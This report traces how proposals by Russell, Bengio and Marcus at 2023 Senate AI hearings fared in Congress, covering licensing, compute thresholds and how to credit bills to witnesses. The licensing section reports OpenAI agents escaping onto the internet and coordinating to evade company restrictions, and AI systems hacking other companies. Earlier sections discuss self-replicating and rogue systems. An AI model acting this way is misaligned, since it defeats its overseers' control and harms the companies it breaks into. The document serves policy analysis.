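# What became of university scientists' AI policy proposals in the US Congress

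## What the scientists proposed in 2023, and how a proposal becomes law

On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the United States Senate's Judiciary Committee held a hearing on how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Two of the three witnesses were university computer scientists. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for work on neural networks. The third witness was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Ten weeks earlier the same subcommittee had heard Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. All three academics wanted a federal agency, licences, outside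 testing, public money for safety research and some kind of international body. Russell and Marcus also wanted a power to pull dangerous systems off the market, and Russell and Bengio wanted the government to track the computing used for the largest systems.

ChatGPT had been public for eight months when the hearing opened. On 21 July seven leading AI companies had given the White House voluntary promises on safety, which Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat chairing the hearing, called "unspecific and unenforceable". The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), quotes his aim as "to use this hearing to write real laws, enforceable laws". Before any witness spoke, he listed the rules he had in mind: licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, testing and audits by third parties or a new public body, limits on AI in elections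 and nuclear warfare, and duties to label AI output and open data to researchers. He had already read the witnesses' written statements, so the fact that he spoke first doesn't show that the ideas were his. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, agreed that Congress should act but doubted that it would. He said he had seen plenty of talk about the big technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote.

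### Russell: forbid the behaviour, recall the product

Russell told the senators that he supported third-party testing, licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body, all of which the subcommittee had discussed before. He then added four demands:

- an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine;
- no algorithms that can decide to kill human beings, particularly when attached to nuclear weapons;
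- a kill switch, for use whenever a system breaks into other computers or copies itself;
- recall from the market of any system that breaks the rules, for anything from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* gives more exact versions of these proposals. It turns the kill switch into a "termination obligation", an idea Russell took from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. Providers would have to build in a mechanism that demonstrably stops the system and any copies or active programs it has created, and use it when they detect certain conditions, such as self-replication. Russell's ban on killing would prohibit computers from controlling any physical device designed to inflict physical harm. Recall would mean immediate withdrawal from the market, possibly with fines.

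Russell proposed banning specific behaviours because, he wrote, nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would bar only systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. Legislators can instead list things that no acceptable system does. His technical examples were self-replication and breaking into other computers, and he added defamation and help with chemical or biological weapons. He considered these rules necessary for safety but not sufficient, so a system that passes may still be dangerous. Providers would have to show that their systems meet the criteria, as they do in aviation or pharmaceuticals, and Russell accepted that some might be unable to.

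He also argued that the threat of recall would push companies to spend their own money on understanding how their systems work. A company that had to keep a recalled system off the market until it could show that the fault would never recur might go out of business. He estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect, and no government agency could match that spending. The incentive depends on somebody actually ordering recalls. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remarked that consumers had often ignored the recalls he dealt with, and that the power needed "teeth".

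Later in the hearing, Amodei raised a harder problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or cut off a user, but a developer loses that control after releasing a model for anyone to download. Russell's written statement proposes a partial solution in hardware. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so governments might require computers to check all software before running it and refuse any that lacks the required safety properties. At first, computers could check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer; eventually, the software would carry its own mathematical proof of safety. Russell admitted that this change, by far the most ambitious he asked for, would be "a huge lift" for everyone concerned.

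The rest of his list reads more like ordinary regulation. He called for licensing providers and registering hardware, software systems and "possibly" large training runs. He noted that American restaurants need about ten permits to open, and that some 50,000 new ones open every year. He wanted an agency that could write its own rules, because the field moves faster than statutes. The European Union had needed to add a new section to its AI Act for language models, which the drafters had not foreseen. He also asked for far more federal research support than the National Science Foundation's small new programme provided, and mentioned the idea of an international organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

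### Bengio: licences, research and a defence against rogue systems

Bengio organised his testimony around four things that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match human intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. Based on these, he called for action in three areas within months.

One proposal was national and international regulation. People and organisations would need licences, with standard duties to assess and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits, and governments would restrict systems whose risks were unacceptable. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio went further and proposed making it a crime to develop or deploy systems with dangerous capabilities. He also asked for documentation before training, before deployment and afterwards, for registration of advanced systems trained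 with more than a specified amount of computation, and for a treaty supported by a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wanted strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems built with methods prone to giving them their own goals, such as reinforcement learning, until there was clear evidence that the systems were safe.

Russell's next request was for safety research. His written statement compares the effort needed with the space programme or nuclear technology, but in his spoken testimony he said the world should spend at least as much on protection as on making AI more capable. He repeated this when Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. If Russell's figure of $10 billion a month for AI development is roughly right, matching it would have meant spending about $120 billion a year, when the entire National Science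 Foundation budget was about $10 billion. No other request in either hearing was as large, and it is one of the easiest to check later because appropriations are public.

Bengio's most unusual proposal was for laboratories that would develop countermeasures against rogue AI, meaning systems that act against human interests outside anyone's control. He told the senators that regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not show how he reached that figure, so it reflects his confidence more than any measurement of the risk. Some risk would remain, he argued, especially from people who ignore the law. The laboratories should be highly secure, spread over several countries, under multilateral oversight, and preferably neither commercial nor governmental. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States,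 the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He wanted the laboratories spread out for political as well as scientific reasons. A country that controlled a superhuman AI might stop being a democracy, and its partners would then need the means to resist it.

### Marcus, and what a licence is

Marcus had appeared on 16 May 2023 with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Hendrix (2023) recorded the session in *Transcript* for the website Tech Policy Press. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Marcus proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines; a nimble agency to monitor products before and after release, "with authority to call things back"; and money for AI safety research. Elsewhere in the hearing he said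 the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI, and he also supported an international agency.

Senators may send witnesses further questions after a hearing. In his answers of 13 June, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) expanded his proposals to include audits of systems already in use, disclosure of training data, and access for independent scientists. Under the review he proposed, a company planning a large release would submit a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough. Outside experts could then demand more data or further safeguards. A small research release would need little more than registration.

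All three professors asked for licences, but they meant different things by the word. Russell would license the provider. Bengio would license companies and also individuals with access to highly capable systems, much as a state licenses airline pilots. He would also require a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to serve the public good, so that power was not concentrated in a few firms. In May Marcus spoke of a licence that a developer earns by showing that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. In June he wrote of licensing and watermarking deployed systems so that courts could trace liability, which is closer to registering a system than to approving it. Altman wanted an agency to license work above a certain scale of capability and to take the licence away from developers who broke safety standards. A bill could therefore satisfy one of these men without satisfying the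 others. Montgomery did not want a new agency, and IBM's position was that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI through existing bodies.

The House of Representatives also took evidence. On 22 June 2023 its Science Committee heard five witnesses, including Dewey Murdick, executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The hearing was titled "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The Senate's July hearing was titled "Principles for Regulation".

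### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Any law of this kind has to say which systems it covers. Nobody in either hearing wanted a student's project to need a federal licence. The usual target is the *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because a frontier model may be unremarkable two years later, drafters look for something they can measure.

Most often they choose computation. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text or other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. "Compute" in this sense is the count of arithmetic operations that the training takes. A rule of thumb puts it at six operations for each parameter and each piece of text: about two to produce a prediction and four to work out the correction. Russell's statement describes the ChatGPT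 model of the time as having 175 billion parameters and training on several hundred billion words. Taking 300 billion pieces of text,

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

A *compute threshold* is a number of operations above which a legal duty applies. Many American bills set it at 10²⁶, roughly 300 times the figure calculated above.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia in May that a compute threshold was the easiest way to decide which models to cover, though perhaps not the best, and that the number would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He would have preferred to define the covered models by what they can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Those capabilities are closer to what people fear, but a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas it can learn what a model can do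 only by testing it. Amodei told the July hearing that the science of such testing was in its infancy. A compute threshold is an imperfect measure of danger because it may miss a small model that was trained cleverly and cover a large one that does nothing dangerous. Bengio asked for registration above a specified amount of compute but did not say what that amount should be.

### From testimony to law

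Testimony has no legal force, and a committee need not do anything with it beyond printing the record. A proposal advances only if a member of Congress takes it up, often in stages. Members may publish a *framework*, an outline of what a law should contain, as Blumenthal and Hawley did in September 2023. They may also circulate a *discussion draft*, which is full bill text put out for comment. Neither has any formal standing. The legislative process begins with *introduction*, when a member formally files a bill and becomes its sponsor. Colleagues who add their names are cosponsors. A member needs nobody's permission to introduce a bill, so a bill with a single sponsor is weak evidence of support.

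The chamber then sends the bill to the committee that handles its subject, a step called *referral*. If the committee's chair chooses, the committee holds a *markup*, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on. The full chamber may then debate the bill and hold a *floor vote*. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate, so a contested bill normally needs votes from both parties. *Enactment*, when the bill becomes law, requires the other chamber to pass the same text and the president to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

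Most bills never get past committee. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the most recent to finish its term, members introduced more than 15,000 bills. Fewer than 300 became law, and the great majority of the rest never had a committee vote. A committee receives hundreds of bills and has time to mark up only a fraction of them, but the chair's control over the agenda matters more. A chair who dislikes a bill, or whose party leaders dislike it, can leave it off the agenda, and the procedures for forcing it out of committee are difficult and rarely work. Many sponsors know this and introduce bills to stake out a position or start a negotiation.

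AI bills face an extra obstacle because several committees share responsibility for the subject. The Judiciary Committee held the hearings with Russell, Bengio and Marcus, but the Senate Commerce Committee oversees most science and technology policy. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee similarly said in May that the two committees would have to decide together how to proceed on online privacy. Each Congress also lasts only two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end of it dies. A sponsor who still wants the bill must reintroduce it and start the process again. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

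Members who cannot get a separate vote on an AI measure often try to get around the committee bottleneck by attaching it to a *must-pass bill*, one that Congress passes every year because the government cannot easily do without it. The largest regular one is the defense authorization act, which sets policy for the armed forces. Negotiators from the two chambers settle the final text largely in private, and they can drop a provision that one chamber has already approved without anyone having to vote against it. The 2 per cent figure slightly understates a proposal's chances, since the text of a dead bill sometimes becomes law inside another one.

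### A scale for outcomes

These stages form a scale for how far each of the professors' proposals got. A proposal's score is the highest level that any version of it reached.

| Level | Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testimony | A witness asked for it, and no member of Congress has published anything that takes it up |
| 1 | Framework | Members have put it in a published outline |
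| 2 | Discussion draft | Members have released legal text for comment |
| 3 | Introduction | A sponsor has filed a bill that contains it |
| 4 | Committee approval | A committee has voted for it at markup |
| 5 | One chamber | The House or the Senate has passed it |
| 6 | Law | It has taken effect as a statute, alone or inside a must-pass bill |

Two bills that came up at the July hearing show how the scale works. Blumenthal and Hawley had recently introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have denied AI companies the legal shield that protects social media firms from lawsuits over what their users post. It never left committee, so it scores 3. Blackburn told the witnesses she hoped her Kids Online Safety Act would leave committee that week. It did, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 a year later, but that Congress ended without a House vote. The bill scores 5, although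 it never became law.

A score alone can mislead. A bill with one sponsor and a bill with twenty from both parties both score 3, so the sponsors' names and parties have to be listed beside the score. If a provision is removed from a must-pass bill, it is scored by the furthest stage it reached before removal. A proposal may also change as it advances. If a professor proposed a licence and Congress voted for a voluntary test instead, the vote counts towards the test's score, and the licence keeps the score it already had.

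## When a bill can be credited to a witness

The scale measures how far a proposal got in Congress. Whether a professor's testimony got it there is a separate matter, and people discussing it often confuse four claims:

- **Resemblance:** the bill contains what the witness asked for.
- **Sequence:** the sponsor acted after the witness spoke.
- **Credit:** the sponsor names the testimony as a source.
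- **Dependence:** without the testimony, the bill would have been different or would not exist.

Only dependence is influence in the ordinary sense. It is also the hardest to establish, because most of the evidence for it is in private files.

### Shared wording

Resemblance is easiest to measure when both documents are in legal language. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) compared bills using a method that biologists developed for genetic sequences. They split all versions of all bills from the Congress of 2009 and 2010 into 119,704 sections and searched for pairs that shared a run of ten words. The program works outwards from each shared run, raising the score for every matching character and lowering it for every mismatch, and stops when there are too many mismatches. It can therefore detect a borrowed clause even when a few words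 have been changed.

Human readers judged 3,400 of the matched passages to determine what score indicated a shared policy idea. The resulting cut-off caught 97 per cent of the genuine cases, but about a third of the pairs it flagged were false alarms. Most of these were boilerplate, such as clauses requiring a report. The researchers then built a better filter for boilerplate.

Wilkerson and colleagues tried the method on the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those 204 bills, though every Republican in Congress opposed the Act. One match was a rule that employers must give nursing mothers breaks and a private place to express milk. Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney had proposed nearly the same words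 in identical bills in 2009, and Maloney later said publicly that the provision was theirs. The wording, the dates and a sponsor's statement all support the link, which is about as strong as public evidence gets. Even so, Wilkerson and colleagues consider it "impossible to prove" that one bill inspired another. They also warn that if an early version of the eventual law was already public, the other bill may have copied from it.

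Testimony is harder to match than bills because witnesses don't speak in statutory language. In his Duke University doctoral dissertation, *Using Ideas As My Maps*, Lerner (2017) tried to match testimony to four financial laws. He used plagiarism software to find runs of at least five words that appeared in both a hearing speech and a section of the bill, then removed agency names and stock phrases by hand. About 6 per cent of the speeches (659 of 10,511) shared wording with the bill under discussion. The rate was 16 per cent for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks merge with insurers and securities firms, 7 per cent for the Dodd-Frank Act, the large financial reform of 2010, and only 2 per cent for the bank rescue of 2008. Lerner attributes the low figure for the rescue to its simplicity, because giving the Treasury money to buy bad assets required little expert drafting.

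Academics did comparatively well in the Dodd-Frank hearings. A professor's speech had about 1.7 times the odds of sharing wording with the bill, after Lerner controlled for the complexity of the subject, campaign donations and whether the speaker lived near Washington. In one of his four models, though, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Lerner counts 158,113 "reused ideas" in 500 Dodd-Frank speeches, or over 300 per speech. A single speech is unlikely to contain that many ideas, so the total presumably counts the same phrases many times across sections and drafts. His example of a match, a passage on standardising credit ratings, comes from Bill Foster, a physicist who was also a congressman from Illinois. As a member, Foster could have put his own words into the bill without any witness persuading him. Lerner accepts that the method cannot identify where an idea began.

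Searching for shared passages would also miss much of what the AI professors wanted. Russell asked for a kill switch that companies must use if a system copies itself. A drafter could turn that into two pages of law without keeping five of his words in a row. Blumenthal and Hawley's September framework contains no legal text to match. A long shared passage would be good evidence that a bill borrowed from a witness, but not finding one is very weak evidence against borrowing.

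### Dates, thanks and drafts

Dates can sometimes rule out a witness's influence. If a senator published a proposal before the witness had any contact with Congress, the witness didn't cause it. But witnesses submit written statements before the hearing and may talk to staff for months before that, so the date of their spoken testimony is a poor starting point for the comparison.

Timing is also weak evidence of a witness's influence because committees choose their witnesses. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witness appearances. Universities and think tanks together supplied about 8 per cent of the witnesses, and government agencies about 25 per cent. The minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but otherwise the chair has the final say, and some committees pick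 people to represent one view. If a chair who already favours licensing invites three witnesses who agree with him, his bill will follow their testimony and resemble it, even though his own opinion led him to invite them and to write the bill.

A sponsor's thanks are stronger evidence, since the sponsor ought to know who influenced the bill. But they are also publicity, because thanking experts is easy and makes a bill look well founded. Often the thanks are too vague to credit any particular witness. When six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a later bill on the oversight of advanced AI, Representative Scott Peters credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving it, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. That could include almost anyone who wrote in. A witness's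 influence can also go unacknowledged, because an aide may take an idea from a written statement and never mention it.

Showing that a bill depended on a witness's proposal requires a drafting history: successive drafts, staff emails, comments from outsiders, and interviews with the people who chose between versions. Historians will have to wait for most of this. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, Senate committees generally keep their records closed for at least 20 years, and members own the papers of their personal offices. Published drafts are a partial substitute. Peters said he had backed an initial draft of the FRONTIER Act so that its sponsors could develop a better bill. Anyone can compare a public draft with the bill as introduced to see what changed, but not whose comments led to the changes.

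### The Section 230 bill

The clearest acknowledgement of testimony in the 2023 hearings concerns a proposal that was not on the professors' main lists. In June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 is a 1996 provision that gives social media firms legal protection. The bill would have removed that protection for claims involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound.

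In July, Blumenthal said that panelists at the subcommittee's previous two hearings had argued that the shield should not apply to AI, and that he and Hawley introduced the bill "based on that feedback", according to the transcript published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. If his summary of the panelists is fair, the bill passes the tests of resemblance, sequence and credit.

The two senators probably didn't need the panel to give them the idea for the bill. Both had put their names to the EARN IT Act in 2020, which would have narrowed Section 230's protection for material showing child sexual abuse. In February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument that Section 230 would not protect content an AI generates. The two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 said much the same a month later. The panelists may still have affected the timing, or reassured the sponsors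 that the bill was sound.

Hawley also described the bill differently, as a guarantee that Americans could take AI companies to court, and did not mention the panelists. Blumenthal named none of them. When Senator Kennedy asked Marcus in May what reforms he wanted, Marcus did not list Section 230. The bill is therefore fair evidence that the subcommittee listened to witnesses, but very weak evidence that it listened to any of the three professors.

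### Who gave Blumenthal the licence?

On licensing, ideas seem to have passed in both directions between senators and witnesses. Blumenthal had licences on his list before any witness spoke, and Russell endorsed them as an idea the subcommittee had already discussed. A reader who saw only Russell's endorsement and the September framework might wrongly think Russell had supplied the idea.

Blumenthal introduced his list as "building on our previous hearing". If testimony moved him towards licences, the more likely source is the May session with Altman, Marcus and Montgomery, where Altman and Marcus both asked for licensing. Altman's request may have carried more weight because he was asking for limits on his own company. Senator Dick Durbin said that day that he could not recall large corporations coming to the Senate and pleading for regulation.

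Another item in Blumenthal's July opening does point to Bengio. Blumenthal wanted the new agency to invest in research on "countermeasures" against autonomous, out-of-control AI, which resembles the defensive laboratories in Bengio's written statement. Blumenthal had read that statement, and he later asked all three witnesses whether such countermeasures were achievable and whether the new agency should develop them. No document proves the connection, but the evidence for it is considerably better than the evidence that Blumenthal got the idea of licensing from Russell or Bengio.

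The same hearing shows that a bill can resemble testimony because the chair prompted the witnesses. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had discussed writing private rights of action, which would let individuals sue AI companies directly, into legislation. He told the witnesses that he hoped they would endorse the idea, then remarked, "I see nodding heads, for the record." Anyone who later compares a bill containing such a right with the transcript will find three experts in favour of it, but they signalled their support after Blumenthal had asked for it.

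### CSET's claim

Outside organisations also describe their own influence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later published an account of how its work related to the framework. CSET pointed out that its director, Dewey Murdick, had testified in the House in June that the country "may need" a new agency to check how people use AI and to license AI software. It also cited its research since 2020 on AI accidents, including work with a public database of incidents, as a starting point for deciding what harms licensed companies should prevent.

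The account shows that Murdick testified about eleven weeks before the framework came out, and that both he and the framework mentioned licensing. But he testified to a House committee, five weeks after Altman and Marcus had asked Blumenthal for licensing in person and in firmer terms. CSET did not identify a meeting, a staff member or a passage that came from its work, and it did not claim to have drafted anything. It wrote that "we hope our work continues to inform policy proposals like the Blumenthal/Hawley framework". The word "continues" implies some past influence, but the account offers no evidence of this from the senators' side. The claim could still be true, because think tanks often brief staff privately and CSET may have done so here.

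### When everybody asks for the same thing

Licensing had so many advocates in 2023 that removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. If two stones hit a window together and either would have broken it, removing one stone would not have saved the window, but the stones still broke it. Similarly, the framework might have been the same if any one of Russell, Bengio, Marcus and Altman had been absent, even if the senators would never have proposed licences had all four been absent.

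Advocacy groups also made proposals. On the day of the July hearing, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, issued a statement by its executive director, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI* (Aguirre, 2023). Aguirre asked for powers to pause AI development, registration of large groups of computing resources, audits, licences for deployment and clear red lines, and called safety research funding crucial. The institute and the scientists were not independent voices, since Russell, Bengio and Marcus had all signed its open letter in March calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

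The overlap varies a good deal from one proposal to another:

| Proposal | Professors who made it | Others who asked for it or something close by 25 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Russell, Bengio, Marcus | Altman, Murdick (as a possibility), the Future of Life Institute |
| Outside testing or audits | Russell, Bengio, Marcus | Amodei, the Future of Life Institute |
| Money for safety research | Russell, Bengio, Marcus | Amodei (for research on measuring risks), the Future of Life Institute |
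| Registration of large-scale computing | Russell, Bengio | The Future of Life Institute |
| Specific forbidden behaviours | Russell | The Future of Life Institute (red lines, without a list) |
| A duty to build in an off-switch | Russell | The Center for AI and Digital Policy, from which he took it |
| Recall | Russell, Marcus | None of the other witnesses or groups discussed here |
| Laboratories for countermeasures | Bengio | None of the other witnesses or groups discussed here |

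Amodei's testing proposal was close to a licence in effect. He told the senators that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests before public release, with some run by third parties and government national security experts. Anthropic could have influenced a later bill with mandatory testing as much as any university.

A match in one of the crowded rows is poor evidence that a sponsor drew on a professor, because the match would be almost as likely if he hadn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan for regulating AI would include licences 80 per cent of the time if its sponsor had relied on Russell and 70 per cent of the time if he had not, because so many others were asking for them. Someone who began at even odds that the sponsor relied on Russell should move only from 50 to about 53 per cent on seeing licences in the plan. Now suppose a plan would include countermeasure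 laboratories 40 per cent of the time if the sponsor had relied on Bengio and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. Seeing them should move the same reader from 50 to about 95 per cent. The real numbers are unknown, but a rare proposal is much better evidence than a popular one. Unusual details, such as Russell's requirement that the off-switch also stop any copies a system has made, can also be good evidence.

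### Whether hearings are only for show

Crediting a bill to a witness assumes that testimony can change something, which many political scientists have doubted. In the sceptical view, which Lerner traces to the political scientist David Mayhew, members use hearings to advertise positions they already hold, and the chair chooses witnesses to repeat them. Blumenthal's nodding heads fit that description fairly well, and he opened the July hearing by saying he had already concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency.

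Research on how members of Congress treat experts also supports the sceptics. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, compares the questions that legislators put to researchers and to other witnesses in hearings from 1997 to 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded (spoke for political effect) more when questioning researchers, especially those from think tanks and on polarised issues. Republicans grandstanded more and engaged less with the analysis, particularly when the witness came from a university. *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, Faunalytics' summary of research from 2017 to 2019, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. That research included interviews with congressional staff and a survey of 68 scientists working in congressional offices.

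The evidence on who gets invited is more favourable to hearings. Ban and colleagues found that House committees invited relatively more witnesses from universities and think tanks when no bill was attached to the hearing. When there was a bill, they turned to labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them who would be pleased or angered by it. Committees seem to want researchers while they are still working out what to propose. The July hearing looks exploratory, since it had no bill attached and two of its three witnesses were professors, but it was held in the Senate and the findings are about House committees.

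Researchers also offered more substance. In a count based on a word list, they and officials used the highest proportion of words associated with analysis. Ban, Park and You (2022) later warned that such lists may be incomplete and replaced theirs with human judgements, so the earlier ranking is only a rough guide. Lerner cites older interviews in which members said that hearings gave them most of the information they needed to legislate, and senior aides said that strong testimony could decide whether a member pursued a policy. Members and aides run the hearings, so they have a reason to say this, but they also saw the hearings first-hand.

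The two views are compatible. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that legislators use hearings strategically both to acquire information and to spread it. However, these studies are unlikely to settle the AI cases, because the transcripts in *Scientists in Congress* end in 2018, Lerner studied financial laws, and Wilkerson and colleagues studied bills from 2009 and 2010. AI was also new to most senators in 2023, and they had not yet divided over it along party lines, which may have given experts more influence than they have on taxes or health care.

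A more modest defence of hearings is that they change which options a politician can mention without embarrassment. Blumenthal called the fear of self-replicating machines a "science fiction image", then said the witnesses had reinforced it in their written statements and had given "objective, fact-based views" of the danger, up to human extinction. A senator who worries aloud about rogue AI sounds much less odd when a Turing Award winner has just said the same under oath. On this account, the professors could matter even if no bill used their wording.

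The claim that testimony made strange proposals respectable could explain almost any outcome, and the professors weren't the only people making them respectable. On 30 May 2023, Altman, Amodei, Bengio, Russell and hundreds of others had signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Still, the claim can be checked. If it is right, recall, defensive laboratories and bans on self-replication should turn up in bills by members who never sat on Blumenthal's subcommittee. Licences and audits are a poor test because they were already respectable by July 2023.

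## A licensing agency for AI developers

No proposal in the 2023 hearings had more support than licensing AI developers, which three professors, the head of OpenAI and the presiding senator all wanted. Yet the first bill that clearly requires a company to have government permission before it builds advanced AI seems to be one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had earlier published an outline of a similar plan, but it never became a bill. A group led by Senator Mitt Romney had also written a bill, which let officials veto individual models but did not require developers to have a license.

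### Licences, approvals, registers and reports

Politicians have used the word "licence" for rules that differ a good deal in strength.

| Rule | What the company must do | What officials can do | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Send in certain facts, such as test results or accidents | Read them, and fine a company that hides them | A hospital reporting measles cases |
| Registration | Put itself or its model on an official list | See who is active, but not turn away a complete form | Registering a car |
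| Model approval | Submit one model for a decision | Refuse that model | The FDA approving a medicine |
| Developer licence | Qualify as a company, and go on qualifying | Refuse or withdraw permission to do the work at all | A state licensing a doctor |

A company that loses its licence has to stop selling and training models, while one that fails to get approval for a single model can go on selling its others and train a replacement. Revoking a licence is therefore a much bigger threat, though perhaps a less believable one, because officials may hesitate to shut down a company whose models run in thousands of hospitals and banks.

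It also matters whether developers need a license to build a model or only to release it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A rule that applies only once a company sells a product would do little about an accident inside the laboratory.

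Licensing AI developers would not require a new agency, since Congress could direct the Commerce Department to issue the licences. Congress could also create an AI department that only did research. H.R. 9323, a House bill from June 2026, would establish a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence and is now before the House Oversight Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9323 (119th) Legislative Design*.

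Russell wanted a new agency because he expected it to act quickly. Opponents reply that the country's existing regulators for medicine, banking and aviation already know their fields. IBM took that view in 2023. Forkast reported that in September 2026 all G20 members also endorsed principles that advise against new regulators for AI alone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who co-hosted the G20 meeting, said that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem".

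Relying on existing regulators works well for a chatbot that gives medical advice, which the FDA can examine as a medical product, but less well for the general-purpose model it runs on, which belongs to no particular industry. If that model could help someone build a weapon, it is hard to say which existing regulator should have stopped it.

### The case for licensing, and where people reject it

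The argument for licences rests on four claims:

1. Frontier AI could cause severe harm.
2. Lawsuits come too late to prevent it.
3. Officials can judge in advance whether a developer or a model is safe enough.
4. The harm avoided is worth more than the competition and innovation lost.

Anyone who rejects one of these has a reason to reject licensing.

In 2023 the severe harm cited in support of licensing was mostly a forecast. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted strict federal rules, put catastrophic risks three to ten years away and listed malicious use and rogue systems among the causes. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper that October that fear of extinction and licensing were both bad ideas. But the case for licences does not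 depend on a risk of extinction. The Romney group's bill is about weapons and cyberattacks, and two of its five sponsors were Republicans who said they wanted American AI companies to dominate. By 2026 Sanders and Casar could also point to actual incidents, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their systems had hacked into other companies.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the trade-off between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because the prospect of paying damages makes them use what they know. It works badly when a company could do more damage than it can pay for, or when victims can't prove who hurt them. AI companies know far more about their models than any official, but they could also cause losses beyond their means. A company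 worth $50 billion that risks a $1 trillion disaster can lose only 5 per cent of what the disaster would cost everybody else.

Some lawyers think that courts could close this gap. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages in cases where an AI system did modest harm but could easily have done harm too large to compensate. Developers would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened. This works only if smaller accidents happen first and somebody sues over them. The Center for AI Policy wanted both licences and liability. It proposed that a developer whose model causes more than $100 million in damage should pay even if nobody can prove carelessness. It argued that the field changes too fast for courts to know what careful practice looks like.

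The professors' own testimony raises a problem for their proposal, because it isn't obvious what a licensing official would check to judge safety in advance. Russell admitted that nobody can yet write a general safety criterion, and Amodei said the science of testing is still young.

Russell would leave the proof to the developer, so the effect of licensing would depend on the standard of proof. If officials require real proof and nobody can supply it, licensing amounts to a ban, which Russell was willing to accept. If they accept a description of the company's safety procedures instead, any company that can write a good description will get a license. A sensible standard may exist between these two, but no witness in the two Senate hearings specified one in enough detail for an official to apply it.

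Marcus himself warned in May 2023 that a badly designed licensing system might do little except keep small companies out, because only large ones could afford to comply. In the worst version, which economists call *regulatory capture*, the industry ends up steering its regulator. Altman's support for licences made some people suspicious for this reason.

The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, and Altman said in the same hearing that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source work. A compute threshold exempts them automatically as long as large training runs remain expensive. The Center for AI Policy also wanted a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that forecast demand or detect fraud. These measures help small companies but do less to keep the regulator independent. An agency that supervises only five companies will probably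 hire from them and rely on them for information.

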